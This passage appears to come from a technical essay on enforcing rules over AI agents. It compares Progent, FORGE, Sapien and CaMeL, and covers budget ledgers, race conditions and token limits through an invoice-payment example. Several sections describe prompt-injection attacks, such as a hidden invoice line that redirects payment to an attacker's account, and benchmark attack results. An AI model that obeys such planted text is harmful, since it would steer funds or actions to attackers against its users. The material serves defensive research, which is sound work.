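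*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent relies on a model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates a policy, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The solver largely resolves the first problem, provided that whoever approves policy expansions rejects the bad ones. It doesn't fix a policy that is too broad from the start. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. If an agent is allowed to buy any of five printers, planted text can still cause it to buy the attacker's.

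Palumbo and colleagues' rules can refer to the most. They write them in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that researchers first developed for querying databases. L1 becomes:

```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a, amount), amount > 500.
```

A FORGE rule can deny any payment above 500. FORGE also records which messages and tool results may have influenced each later event, so a rule can depend on influences from any number of steps back. For example, one rule denies an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it. A rule that checks only the email's address and body can't detect those influences.

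FORGE was tested on newer models than Shi and colleagues used. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ran on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, with the company's policy in the prompt, both with and without FORGE enforcing a Datalog version of it. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail, although Gemini's fell slightly in both. The gains were largest in tasks where FORGE blocked an action, probably because the refusal included a reason and gave the agent a chance to correct itself. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond, and the median task took at most 7% longer.

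FORGE costs more in completed tasks when it has to stop attacks. Palumbo and colleagues also used AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared four configurations, all of which repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results:

| Additional defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
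| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, with rules on what the user requested and where arguments came from | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, with no consequential calls once untrusted text is in the context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The policy in the last row would make the invoice assistant useless, since every invoice is untrusted text and every payment follows one. The policy in the third row is closer to L3. It cut successful attacks to 0.9%, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. The mean run time rose from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds while the median rose by only about 6%, so a minority of runs must have become much slower.

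Progent's results on AgentDojo look better, but the two studies used different attacks, and their agents were not equally vulnerable to begin with. Progent's policy also adapts to each task, whereas Palumbo and colleagues fix theirs in advance so that no model can influence it during a run. They accept that this makes FORGE less suited to tasks that nobody foresaw. These percentages were all measured with GPT-4o, an older model, and a newer one may propose fewer forbidden calls and recover better from a refusal. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

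A check enforces a rule just as reliably when the rule is wrong. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write AgentSpec rules for the household robots. About 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Amazon's product can also turn plain English into Cedar. Palumbo and colleagues offer a similar translation into Datalog and warn that it can omit a condition or invent one. They recommend checking that each requirement has a rule and that each rule comes from a requirement. A person can do this at a glance for L1, but it takes longer for the airline and retail policies in τ²-Bench, which run to hundreds of lines.

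### When the rule is right and the payment is wrong

Even a correct rule fails if the check and the payment tool interpret the same call differently. Suppose the tool accepts an optional currency and the model writes `pay_supplier("Northgate Paper", 450, "GBP")`. A check that looks only at the number allows the call, and the bank pays £450, or about $600. Number formats cause the same problem, since "1.000" means one in the United States and one thousand in Germany. JSON, the text format that the major model providers use for tool calls, doesn't strictly forbid repeating a field. If a call contains "amount" twice, first as 400 and then as 4,000, the check may use the first value and the payment tool the second.

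The remedy is to interpret the call only once. The check parses and normalises the call, rejects any unrecognised field, and gives the tool the normalised version instead of the model's original text. Wu and colleagues require this in their proposed standard, where a decision covers one complete action in a fixed format and any later change to the action requires a new decision. SUDP, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, applies the same idea to human approval. The component that holds the credentials carries out an operation only if the operation matches the standard description the user approved.

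The facts can also change between the check and the payment. For example, the check might confirm at nine o'clock that Northgate is an approved supplier, but the payment waits in a queue until noon. If the finance manager removes Northgate from the list at eleven because of suspected fraud, the payment still goes out. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. L1 is hardly exposed to it, because the amount is in the call itself and only a change to the limit could make the decision out of date. L3 is much more exposed, because it depends on a list that other people edit.

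For L3, the company should check again immediately before the payment and prevent changes to the list until the payment is sent. It should also include the supplier's account number in the approved call. If the call contains only the supplier's name, the payment tool must look up the account later and may find one that an attacker has substituted. ZTAC, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, protects computer resources this way. It identifies the exact target before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that target.

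Wu and colleagues build the second check into the permission itself. A positive decision can lead to a grant, which permits one specific action, works only once, and can expire or be revoked. The payment system checks the grant against current conditions when the harness tries to use it. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded. If a bank's confirmation gets lost and the harness tries again, the same grant can't pay the invoice twice. The researchers, who all work for the same security company, ran the trials on their own small test program. They say the results show that the specification can run, but not that a deployed system would be secure.

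A small gap remains when the facts and the money are in different systems. The company can lock its own supplier list for the second it takes to send a payment, but not the bank's records. If the bank freezes Northgate's account during that second, only the bank can stop the transfer.

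## Budgets and quotas across many calls

L2 caps the day's payments at $1,000, and the simplest way to keep the running total it needs is a counter. If spent(w) is the total paid so far on day w, the check allows a payment of v dollars only if

spent(w) + v ≤ 1,000

and then adds v to spent(w).

The model must not be able to change the clock that decides which day it is, just as it must not be able to change the counter. If the check took the date from the tool call, a deceived model could date a payment tomorrow and use the next day's $1,000 limit. The check should therefore read the time from its own server, in a time zone that the company has fixed. Approvals should also expire at midnight. Otherwise, the check could approve $1,000 late on Monday, and those payments could wait in a queue and leave on Tuesday along with Tuesday's own $1,000. The counter would show no breach, even though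 $2,000 had left the account in a day.

A limit on the total leaves an agent more freedom than a set of smaller limits that add up to the same amount. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of an agent with €2,000 to book three hotel nights. A cap of €600 a night would keep the agent within budget, but it would also rule out one night at €900 and two at €500, a total of €1,900. In the paper's system, the agent attaches a mathematical proof to each tool call, and a small program checks that the proof shows the call can't break the agreed constraints. For a budget like this one, the proof only has to show that total spending stays within €2,000, which an ordinary counter could enforce equally well.

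### Two payments at the same moment

The counter fails when two calls read it before either has changed it. This can easily happen, because a model can propose several tool calls in one turn and a harness may run them in parallel. Suppose the assistant has spent $300 and two $400 payments arrive together:

| Step | What happens | Counter | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment A reads 300 and passes, since 300 + 400 = 700 | $300 | $300 |
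| 2 | Payment B reads 300 and passes for the same reason | $300 | $300 |
| 3 | A goes out, and the check writes 700 | $700 | $700 |
| 4 | B goes out, and the check writes 700 | $700 | $1,100 |

The total is now $100 over L2. The counter is also wrong, so the check would allow another $300, which would bring the total to $1,400.

Microsoft found a related fault in TokenOps, its system for controlling what agents spend on model calls. In a test, a research agent handed its findings to a summarising agent in a separate process. The agents shared a $2 budget, but each process kept its own counter in memory, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft moved the count into one ledger that both agents read and write. This was enough in the test, where the summariser started after the research agent had spent its share. A shared ledger alone doesn't prevent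 the race in the table, where both payments read the same counter.

To prevent the race, the check has to set the money aside before the payment goes out. It keeps two totals for the day, one for settled payments and one for money it is holding:

1. **Reserve.** In one indivisible step, the check tests whether settled + held + v ≤ 1,000. If so, it adds v to the held total under a new identifier. If not, it refuses the call.
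2. **Execute.** The harness sends the payment to the bank with that identifier.
3. **Settle or release.** If the bank confirms the payment, the check moves v from held to settled. If the bank confirms that it rejected the payment, the check subtracts v from held.

Indivisible means that no other call can change the totals between the comparison and the addition. Most databases can guarantee this with a single conditional update:

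```
UPDATE daily_budget
SET held = held + 400
WHERE day = :today
  AND settled + held + 400 <= 1000;
```

The harness may pay only if the database update changed a row. In the example, payment A raises the held total to 400. For payment B, the database then computes 300 + 400 + 400 = 1,100 and changes no row, so the harness may not make the payment.

If the connection drops after the harness sends a payment but before the bank answers, the check must keep the reservation until somebody finds out whether the bank paid. If the check released the $400 and the bank had paid, the assistant could spend another $700 and reach $1,400, which would break L2. If the check keeps the reservation and the bank hadn't paid, the assistant has $400 less to spend for a while, which delays an invoice. Meanwhile, the harness can ask the bank about the payment's identifier, or resend the payment under the same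 identifier if the bank recognises repeats and won't pay twice.

For the same reason, the harness reserves the amount before it pays. A crash between the two steps may leave a reservation with no payment. If the harness paid first, a crash could leave a payment that the counter never includes.

Ciliberto and colleagues describe a stricter ledger, for payments whose final amount the merchant decides. Before asking a payment provider for something like a single-use virtual card, the ledger records an entry j with a maximum amount rⱼ. The provider then issues the card with a spending limit uⱼ, and the merchant charges some amount aⱼ. If B is the budget, the ledger and the provider between them maintain

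aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every entry, and r₁ + r₂ + … ≤ B.

Adding up the entries shows that the merchants can't charge more than B in total. The ledger never removes or lowers an entry, because a merchant may charge the card long after the call has returned. This wastes some of the budget, since a card for €260 uses up €260 even if the hotel charges €240. For L2, the check can safely return money to the budget after a definite rejection, because the bank transfers either a fixed amount or nothing.

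If the provider lets charges run slightly over a card's limit, the ledger must record the limit plus that tolerance. Only the ledger's own program may hold the credential for issuing cards, because a card issued any other way would have no ledger entry.

### What "a day" allows

L2 resets at midnight, so the assistant could pay $1,000 at 11.59 p.m. and another $1,000 two minutes later. An attacker who controls the assistant's payments would choose that moment. A company can prevent this with a sliding window, which adds up the payments from the previous 24 hours whenever a new one arrives. The check then has to store the time of every recent payment, not just a total.

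Another design is a refilling allowance, which programmers call a token bucket. It starts with C dollars, each payment subtracts from it, and it refills at a steady rate ρ until it reaches C again. Over any period of length T it permits at most C + ρT, because the assistant can spend the full allowance at the start and then everything that flows in. The designs differ most in how much can leave within a few minutes:

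| Design | Most within a few minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Most per day in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per calendar day | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 in any 24 hours | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Allowance of $1,000, refilling at $1,000 a day | about $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Allowance of $500, refilling at $500 a day | about $500 | $1,000 | $500 |

The sliding window suits payments best because it caps the loss in any 24 hours at the company's chosen figure and still lets the assistant spend that full amount every day. The smaller allowance halves the damage an attacker can do before anyone notices, but also halves what the assistant can pay. Refilling allowances are more useful for limiting the number of calls to a service, where the aim is to spread the load. They require storing only the current balance and the time of the last update.

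### Costs that appear only afterwards

A tool call that makes a payment includes the amount, so the check can reserve exactly that much. The price of a model call depends on how many tokens the model generates, and the harness normally gets that number only when the call returns. These costs can be large. *Agent Contracts* describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill.

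The monitor in *Agent Contracts* counts usage only after each action, so it can't stop the call that exceeds the budget. The overshoot is still limited if no single call can use more than m. If the harness makes one call at a time and starts none after the budget B has run out, the total stays below B + m. With k calls running in parallel, it stays below B + km.

In one of the paper's experiments, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, and each agent had a share of a common token budget. The paper presents one run as evidence that enforcement works, but in that run the monitor halted an agent only after it had used 56,000 tokens, 40% more than its share of 40,000.

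The paper's headline result is a 90% cut in token use. In that experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for revisions, with models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family:

| | No token limit, up to 6 rounds | 50,000 tokens, up to 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Variance in tokens | 5.29 billion | 10.1 million |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

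The 50,000-token limit can't have caused this saving. Given the mean and variance across 70 runs, no limited run can have used more than about 30,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the other two differences, the lower cap on rounds and the prompts that included the agents' remaining budget. The fall in problems solved was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test this small can't rule out a real loss, and five more failures in 70 would matter to a company.

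A tight limit also hurt performance in a second experiment. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70% and ran out of time on 26%. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, it solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%.

A harness can avoid the overshoot by reserving the most that a model call could cost. It can calculate this from an estimate of the prompt's length and a cap on the output, which the model provider enforces. Suppose 50 cents of a budget remain, input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15. A prompt of 100,000 tokens costs 30 cents, and an output of up to 20,000 tokens could cost another 30, which would exceed the budget. The harness can refuse the call or lower the output cap to about 13,300 tokens, which would cost at most 20 cents. TokenOps has a policy that does this before each call. The estimate of the prompt's length should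 err on the high side. A capped answer may stop halfway and be worthless, and the company still pays for it.

By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the shared ledger before each call and corrects the ledger just after the call. This is faster than reading the shared ledger each time, but it lets two processes briefly overspend together. A stricter mode reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a trip across the network. The default is reasonable for model calls that cost a few cents. For L2, a company needs both the strict mode and an indivisible reservation.

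### Why a monthly cap doesn't stop a runaway

Many companies limit agent costs with a monthly cap on a team or on an API key, the credential that identifies a customer to a model provider. A cap that depends on a bill can't stop a runaway agent, because the total is known only after the costly run has finished. A cap enforced by a gateway, a service that passes on a company's model calls and counts their cost as they happen, can act sooner. Microsoft argues that monthly caps in general act too late, but its own comparison lists several gateways that can stop spending immediately.

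A monthly cap covers many runs, where a run is one task from the first model call to the last. If an ordinary run costs 20 cents and the cap is $3,000, a run that gets stuck in a loop on the second of the month can spend thousands of times its normal cost without reaching the cap. If it does reach the cap, the cap also blocks every other agent on the same key until the month ends.

Microsoft breaks the cost of a run into the price of each call and the number of calls, which grows with the number of steps in a loop and the number of agents working in parallel. A cap on steps alone isn't enough, because one step with a long context and a lot of reasoning can cost far more than another. TokenOps labels every model call with the run it belongs to and gives each run its own budget, which it enforces without using a model to make decisions. At about 80% of the budget, it switches the run to a cheaper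 model or shortens its prompt. At 100%, it halts the run and refuses further calls until a person resumes it.

In 27 trials, the mean cost of a run fell from 6.8 cents without TokenOps to 1.4 cents with it, and the share of runs that finished under the cap rose from 67% to 96%. The sample is small, and the higher share doesn't show that the agents did better work. Without TokenOps, nothing enforced the cap, so the 67% only means that a third of those runs cost more than the cap. Microsoft itself points out that a cost limit doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

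### A worst case that can be read in advance

TokenOps and *Agent Contracts* watch a run as it proceeds. A manager who has to approve the run may want to know the worst case before it starts. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, work this out for jobs made of several steps. In each step an agent makes an attempt, and a separate checker that the agent can't edit decides whether the result is acceptable. Step v may take at most m_v attempts. A step that fails can also send work back to an earlier one, which the researchers call a repair, and the whole job may have at most R rounds of repair. The number of attempts is then at most

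(R + 1) × (sum of m_v over all steps).

Suppose the invoice job has three steps with four attempts each and allows two rounds of repair. It can take at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts, which anyone can compute from the settings file.

The formula depends on a single repair counter for the whole job. A repair gives the steps it reruns a fresh set of attempts. If each step also had its own repair allowance, two steps could send work back to each other forever without either running out of repairs. The counter also has to survive a restart. The researchers' program reads the number of repairs from a log on disk. When they kept the number in memory instead, a restart reset it to zero and the test never ended. L2 has the same weakness if the harness keeps the day's total in its own memory, since anything that crashes the harness would give the assistant another $1,000.

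Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that one of their own limits had no effect during most of a run. Each job had a maximum running time, but the program checked it only between attempts. A job with a limit of 120 seconds spent more than 300 on a single attempt, until an unrelated default setting stopped it. After fixing this, they found that the limits were too short. Of the 69 jobs in their catalogue, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, while a real agent's turn took a median of 48.3 seconds. Nobody had noticed because the test agent finished each attempt in under half a second. They now allow 90 seconds per attempt, plus reserved time for the agent to record what it has done so far.

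The reserve comes out of the declared time. With a limit of ten minutes and a reserve of one, work stops after nine. The checker is exempt from the limit because cutting it off would leave no verdict. A run can therefore last as long as the limit plus the checker's maximum. In the released version that maximum equals the limit, so a run can take up to twice the declared time.

The researchers tested the attempt limits with a scripted worker instead of a model, and the number of attempts matched their prediction in all 13 cases. This shows that the program counts correctly, but it doesn't show how agents behave. The formula gives the number of attempts, not their cost, and one attempt can contain many model calls. If the harness also capped each attempt at $2 by reserving the worst-case cost of each call, the 36 attempts could cost at most $72.

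### Costs that accrue while the agent does nothing

Some costs grow without any further tool calls. Suppose the company lets an agent rent cloud machines to scan old paper invoices, with a budget of $1,000. The machines cost $20 a minute until somebody turns them off. A check on each call can prevent the agent from starting another machine, but the machines already running can exceed the budget even if the agent makes no more calls. The company therefore needs a separate program that regularly checks the bill and can stop the machines without the agent's agreement.

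This program has to act before the money runs out, because stopping takes time. Ciliberto and colleagues work out how early. Let b be the current bill, r the highest rate at which the machines can add to it, p the time between readings, and h the time needed to stop everything. At every moment, the budget B must cover the bill plus the cost of stopping:

b + rh ≤ B.

The program may wait for another period only if this will still hold at the end of it:

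b + r(p + h) ≤ B.

Suppose an agent's machines cost $20 a minute in total and its budget is $1,000. If the enforcer reads the bill every 5 minutes and needs 3 minutes to stop the machines, it must reserve $20 × (5 + 3) = $160, so it can wait for the next reading only if the bill is at most $840. At exactly $840, the bill reaches $940 by the next reading, and stopping the machines uses the last $60. At $841, the same wait would bring the final bill to $1,001, so the enforcer must stop the machines at once, and the final bill is about $901. Reading the bill only every 5 minutes can therefore leave up to $100 of the budget unused. Reading it every minute would cut this to $20.

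Only $60 of the $160 must stay unspent at all times. The other $100 pays for waiting until the next reading. Under the paper's rule, an agent may start another machine as long as the budget still covers a shutdown at the new rate. If the new machine raises the rate to $30 a minute, the shutdown costs $90, and the agent could start the machine with the bill just under $910. But the program can wait another 5 minutes at that rate only if the bill is at most $760, so it would stop all the machines almost immediately. The agent would stay within the budget but waste the cost of starting the machine.

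This calculation assumes that a reading is instantaneous and up to date. The paper shows how to allow for a short gap between one operation and the next by adding it to the waiting time. A gap of half a minute adds $10 to the reserve and lowers the threshold to $830. A bill that lags by an hour is much worse, because the machines could have added $1,200 that isn't on it yet, which is more than the whole budget. The program would then have to calculate the bill from its own record of which machines are running and what they cost. The rate r also has to be a maximum, so nobody else can be allowed to start machines on the same account.

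### Budgets in agent products

Most agent software offers some limit of this kind, but often not a limit on spending. *Agent Contracts* compares eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, mostly using their 2025 documentation. All eight could cap rounds and running time, and all had at least partial limits on tokens, but the paper found no dollar budget in any of them.

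Bhardwaj and colleagues looked at two newer products, both of which are changing quickly. The harness in Microsoft's Agent Framework, introduced in July 2026, limits the number of rounds per request, but they found no documented ceiling on tokens or elapsed time that would stop a run in advance. The open-source harness that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released in August 2026 also caps the number of rounds, and its documentation lists budgets for tokens, cost and time as future work.

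According to Microsoft's comparison, LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare's AI Gateway can all refuse model calls once a budget runs out, but their budgets apply to units such as users, teams or keys, not to runs. Microsoft made the comparison to show what TokenOps adds, and it may understate what LiteLLM offers. Its table lists only project and user budgets for LiteLLM, but its references include LiteLLM documentation on budgets for agent sessions and on reserving spend. A company can also approximate a run budget with an ordinary gateway by issuing a new key for each run, as long as all the run's calls use that key.

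None of these budgets would enforce L2, because they count what the company pays for model calls, not what the assistant pays suppliers. A run that costs 20 cents in tokens can send $10,000 in payments. To enforce L2, the company has to put its own ledger in front of the payment tool or find a bank that will apply a daily limit to the account.

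## Rules about the order of actions and the origin of data

L3 lets the assistant pay only approved suppliers, and only the amount on an invoice it has read. Neither a list of permitted tools nor L2's running total can enforce this, because an invented $420 payment to Northgate Paper uses the same tool and adds the same amount to the total as a genuine one. Enforcing L3 requires a record of earlier calls and what they returned.

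General-purpose assistants have a harder version of this problem. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `send_money` tool. The assistant should use it when the user asks for a refund to whoever paid last week, but using it would be theft if the user had asked for a summary of the inbox. No fixed rule about the tool suits both requests, so Sapien, a policy engine from Google, has a language model write a new policy for each request. The invoice assistant has only one job, so a person could write its policy once, but Sapien's policy language is useful for both kinds of assistant.

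### A policy written from the request alone

Before the agent starts work, a separate language model, the generator, receives the user's request and the documentation of the available tools. It doesn't receive emails, invoices or web pages, so text that an attacker plants there can't reach it. The generator drafts a policy, reviews it against a checklist and writes a final version. Ordinary code then checks every proposed call against this policy. Data from an invoice can supply a value for the check, such as the amount a payment must equal, but it can't change the rule. Progent, by contrast, lets a model revise the policy after reading tool results and relies on a solver to catch any change that expands what the policy allows.

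Two of Sapien's researchers, Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, had earlier proposed the general approach, which they called contextual agent security. Google Cloud now uses it in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

A Sapien policy is a regular expression, the notation that programmers use for text patterns, but with tool calls in place of characters:

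- `a . b` means a, then b.
- `a + b` means one or the other.
- `a*` means a any number of times, including none.
- `a || b` means both, with their steps interleaved in any order.

Sapien allows a call only if the calls so far, including the new one, could begin a permitted sequence. For example, under `read_invoice . pay_supplier`, it refuses a payment until the assistant has read an invoice. Rules can also use data. Writing `@x` after a call saves its arguments and result under the name x, and `PREDICATE(p)` runs a short Python function p on a proposed argument.

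### L3 as a policy

For the request "Pay invoice NP-2041", a policy that expresses L3 in this language could look like this:

```
list_suppliers@approved
  . read_invoice(number="NP-2041")@inv
  . pay_supplier(account=PREDICATE(on_file),
                 amount=PREDICATE(as_invoiced))

def on_file(account):
    supplier = inv.result["supplier"]
    return (supplier in approved.result
            and account == approved.result[supplier])

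def as_invoiced(amount):
    return amount == inv.result["total"]
```

Here `list_suppliers` returns the company's approved suppliers with their account numbers, and `pay_supplier` takes an account number instead of a name. The invoice provides the supplier's name and the total, but the account number comes from the company's list. In a similar distinction by Zhou and Zhang, a document can supply facts for a choice the user has already permitted, but it can't authorise a new recipient.

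Sapien turns the expression into an automaton, a set of states with rules for which calls lead from one to the next. Suppose NP-2041 is a $420 invoice from Northgate, whose account number ends in 4471, and a hidden line in it asks for payment to an account ending in 9026. If the hidden line deceives the model at first, the calls go like this:

| Proposed call | State before | Answer | State after |
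|---|---|---|---|
| `list_suppliers()` | Start | Allowed | List read |
| `read_invoice("NP-2041")` | List read | Allowed | Invoice read |
| `pay_supplier("…9026", 420)` | Invoice read | Refused, because `on_file` is false | Invoice read |
| `pay_supplier("…4471", 420)` | Invoice read | Allowed | Paid |
| `pay_supplier("…4471", 420)` | Paid | Refused, because the policy permits no further call | Paid |

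The first refusal doesn't change the state, so the assistant can still make the correct payment. The last refusal prevents a duplicate payment, but only within this task. If the clerk makes the same request tomorrow, Sapien will write a new policy and start a new automaton. To prevent duplicates across tasks, the company needs a lasting record of paid invoices, like the ledger for L2.

The company also has to keep L1 and L2 as separate checks. Sapien doesn't evaluate the request itself, so if the clerk asks the assistant to pay a $5,000 invoice, the policy will permit it. The generator also can't account for the list of approved suppliers unless the tool documentation or the request mentions it. The request "Pay invoice NP-2041" alone would not lead it to write `on_file`.

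Paying several invoices needs more care. When an agent repeats a call, Sapien saves the results as a list, and a predicate can test whether a proposed amount appears on any invoice in that list. But each predicate checks only its own argument. One could confirm that the account belongs to a supplier with an invoice, and the other could confirm that the amount appears on some invoice, even if the assistant is paying Northgate a sum that another supplier billed. A safer policy repeats the pair "read an invoice, then pay" and compares both the account and the amount with the latest invoice.

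### When a call fits more than one part of the policy

Sometimes a call could belong to more than one part of the policy. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, a user asks an agent to forward an invoice from Acme to the accounts department and to answer a question from Bob. Both jobs begin with a search of the inbox. When the agent searches for "Bob", Sapien keeps two configurations, one for each job the search could belong to. Each configuration pairs a state of the automaton with the data saved so far.

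After a second search, for "Acme", Sapien again has two configurations, which assign the searches in opposite ways. The agent then proposes to forward an email. The test for an Acme invoice succeeds in only one configuration, so Sapien allows the call and discards the other configuration. It refuses a call only when no configuration permits it. The agent can therefore choose the order of its work but cannot skip a required step.

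For other requests, the task isn't known until the agent has started. If a user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the generator can't write rules for those tasks in advance, so it permits the agent to fetch the list and leaves a gap in the policy, written `defer(g)`. Once the agent has the list, Sapien runs the generator again on its contents and puts the resulting rules in the gap.

This lets outside text shape the policy, but Tiffany and colleagues argue that the policy still reflects the user's wishes because the user chose the list as a source of instructions. The argument works for a list that only the user can edit. It would be dangerous for a clerk to tell the assistant to "follow the instructions on the invoice", because anyone who could send an invoice could write part of the policy.

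Code also can't test whether an email faithfully summarises a document, but a Sapien predicate can send a yes-or-no question about it to a language model. If planted text makes that model wrongly accept the summary, the rules on the email's recipient and on the order of calls still apply.

### Testing policies against a hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks. AgentDojo, which Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent, has 97 tasks in four simulated settings, each with 11 to 28 tools. Most of these tasks take no more than five turns. Toolathlon has 108 tasks that take dozens of turns and use real software such as GitHub and Google Workspace, with more than 600 tools in all.

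AgentDojo has a known flaw in a task that asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. The planted attack can overwrite the bill's details, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows a run in which this prevented the agent from finishing the task. Figures for tasks completed under attack can therefore make a defence look more disruptive than it is. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring task completion without attacks.

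To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Most tests instead plant malicious text and count how often the agent follows it, so the result depends partly on how well the model resists. On AgentDojo, they paired every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gave 949 attacks. Toolathlon has no attackers' goals, so they wrote one or two for each task, 212 in total. They assumed that every question put to a language model got the answer the attacker wanted, and that any gap filled from the attacker's text permitted everything.

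For each attack, a program checked whether the policy forbade a tool that the attack needed. On AgentDojo, it also checked whether the policy would allow the benchmark's own attack sequence. A language model then searched for another way to carry out the attack under the policy, and the researchers decided the remaining cases by hand. The percentage of attacks ruled out therefore depends partly on their judgement.

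They compared Sapien with a tool allowlist, which a model also generated for each task, and which permits the listed tools with any arguments:

| Test | Attacks ruled out by the allowlist | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| 20 Toolathlon tasks, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

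The other three models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The figure with no policy is zero by assumption. The comparison slightly favours Sapien, because its generator reviewed its own draft while the allowlist's generator had only one attempt.

The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because most of the attacks there need a tool that the user's task doesn't. On Toolathlon, the researchers deliberately chose attack goals that use the task's own tools and data. Invoice fraud resembles the Toolathlon attacks because it needs only the tool that the assistant uses anyway.

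On both benchmarks, more than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien allowed depended on meaning, usually the meaning of text that the agent writes. One goal on Toolathlon, for example, was to change a candidate's rejection to a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback, which an agent could do with the right tool and in the right file. On AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attacks had the same goal, which was only to make the agent output a certain sentence and didn't require a tool call.

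Other attacks succeeded because the generator wrote a loose policy when the language could express a stricter one. Such policies accounted for 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo. In one AgentDojo case, the policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money. The same omission in a policy for L3 would let an attacker redirect a supplier's payment.

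### Wrong refusals, delay and trust in the generator

On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model. Agents with the allowlist completed up to two fewer. On the full Toolathlon suite, the success rate with Sapien was within 4% of the rate without a policy. Across the four models on the smaller set, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without.

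Wrong refusals mostly happen because the generator has to guess what the agent will find. In one case, the request mentioned the "London Luxury Hotel" but the database called it "London Luxury", so an exact-match test failed. In another, the user asked to change a standing order for rent, which the simulated bank had stored as a one-time payment, and the model judging the change interpreted the request too literally. Some policies also left out a read tool that the agent needed. A policy for L3 would similarly fail if it expected the number 420 and the invoice tool returned the text "$420.00".

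Sapien shows the agent its policy and explains each refusal, which helps only when the agent has another way to do the task. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to an allowed one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. The refused call in AgentDojo was usually essential to the task, such as changing a scheduled payment, so the agent repeated it or gave up.

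Writing the policy also takes time. A typical AgentDojo task took between 66 and 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and between 12 and 62 without it. The generator took about two-thirds of the time with Sapien, while tests in ordinary code took less than a millisecond per call. A company whose assistant only pays invoices could therefore avoid nearly all the delay by writing one policy with a blank for the invoice number. A person could also check that policy before anyone used it.

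Sapien's security depends on the generator faithfully translating the request into a policy. Tiffany and colleagues keep planted text away from the generator because they don't assume it could resist such text. They do assume that nobody has tampered with the generator, that the request really comes from the user, that tools behave as documented, and that no call can bypass Sapien. Even a faithful generator will write a broad policy for a broad request. If the user asks an agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains two Bobs, one of them an attacker, the policy permits a reply to either.

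### CaMeL and the origin of each value

The other main design, CaMeL, came from Google DeepMind in 2025. It also starts from the user's request and keeps outside text away from the planning model, but that model writes a program that carries out the task, where Sapien's generator writes rules for an agent to follow. For "Pay Northgate Paper's invoice NP-2041", the program might be:

```
suppliers = list_suppliers()
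invoice = read_invoice("NP-2041")
total = quarantined_model("What is the total?", invoice)
pay_supplier(account=suppliers["Northgate Paper"], amount=total)
```

The quarantined model is a second language model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a step. A hidden line in the invoice can't cause a second payment, because the program contains only one payment.

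The hidden line could still make the quarantined model report the wrong total. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how these labels work. The interpreter that runs the program tracks them, and before each tool call a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. To enforce L3, the policy could require that the account number depend only on the user's request and the company's supplier list, so that text in the invoice could affect the amount but not where the money goes.

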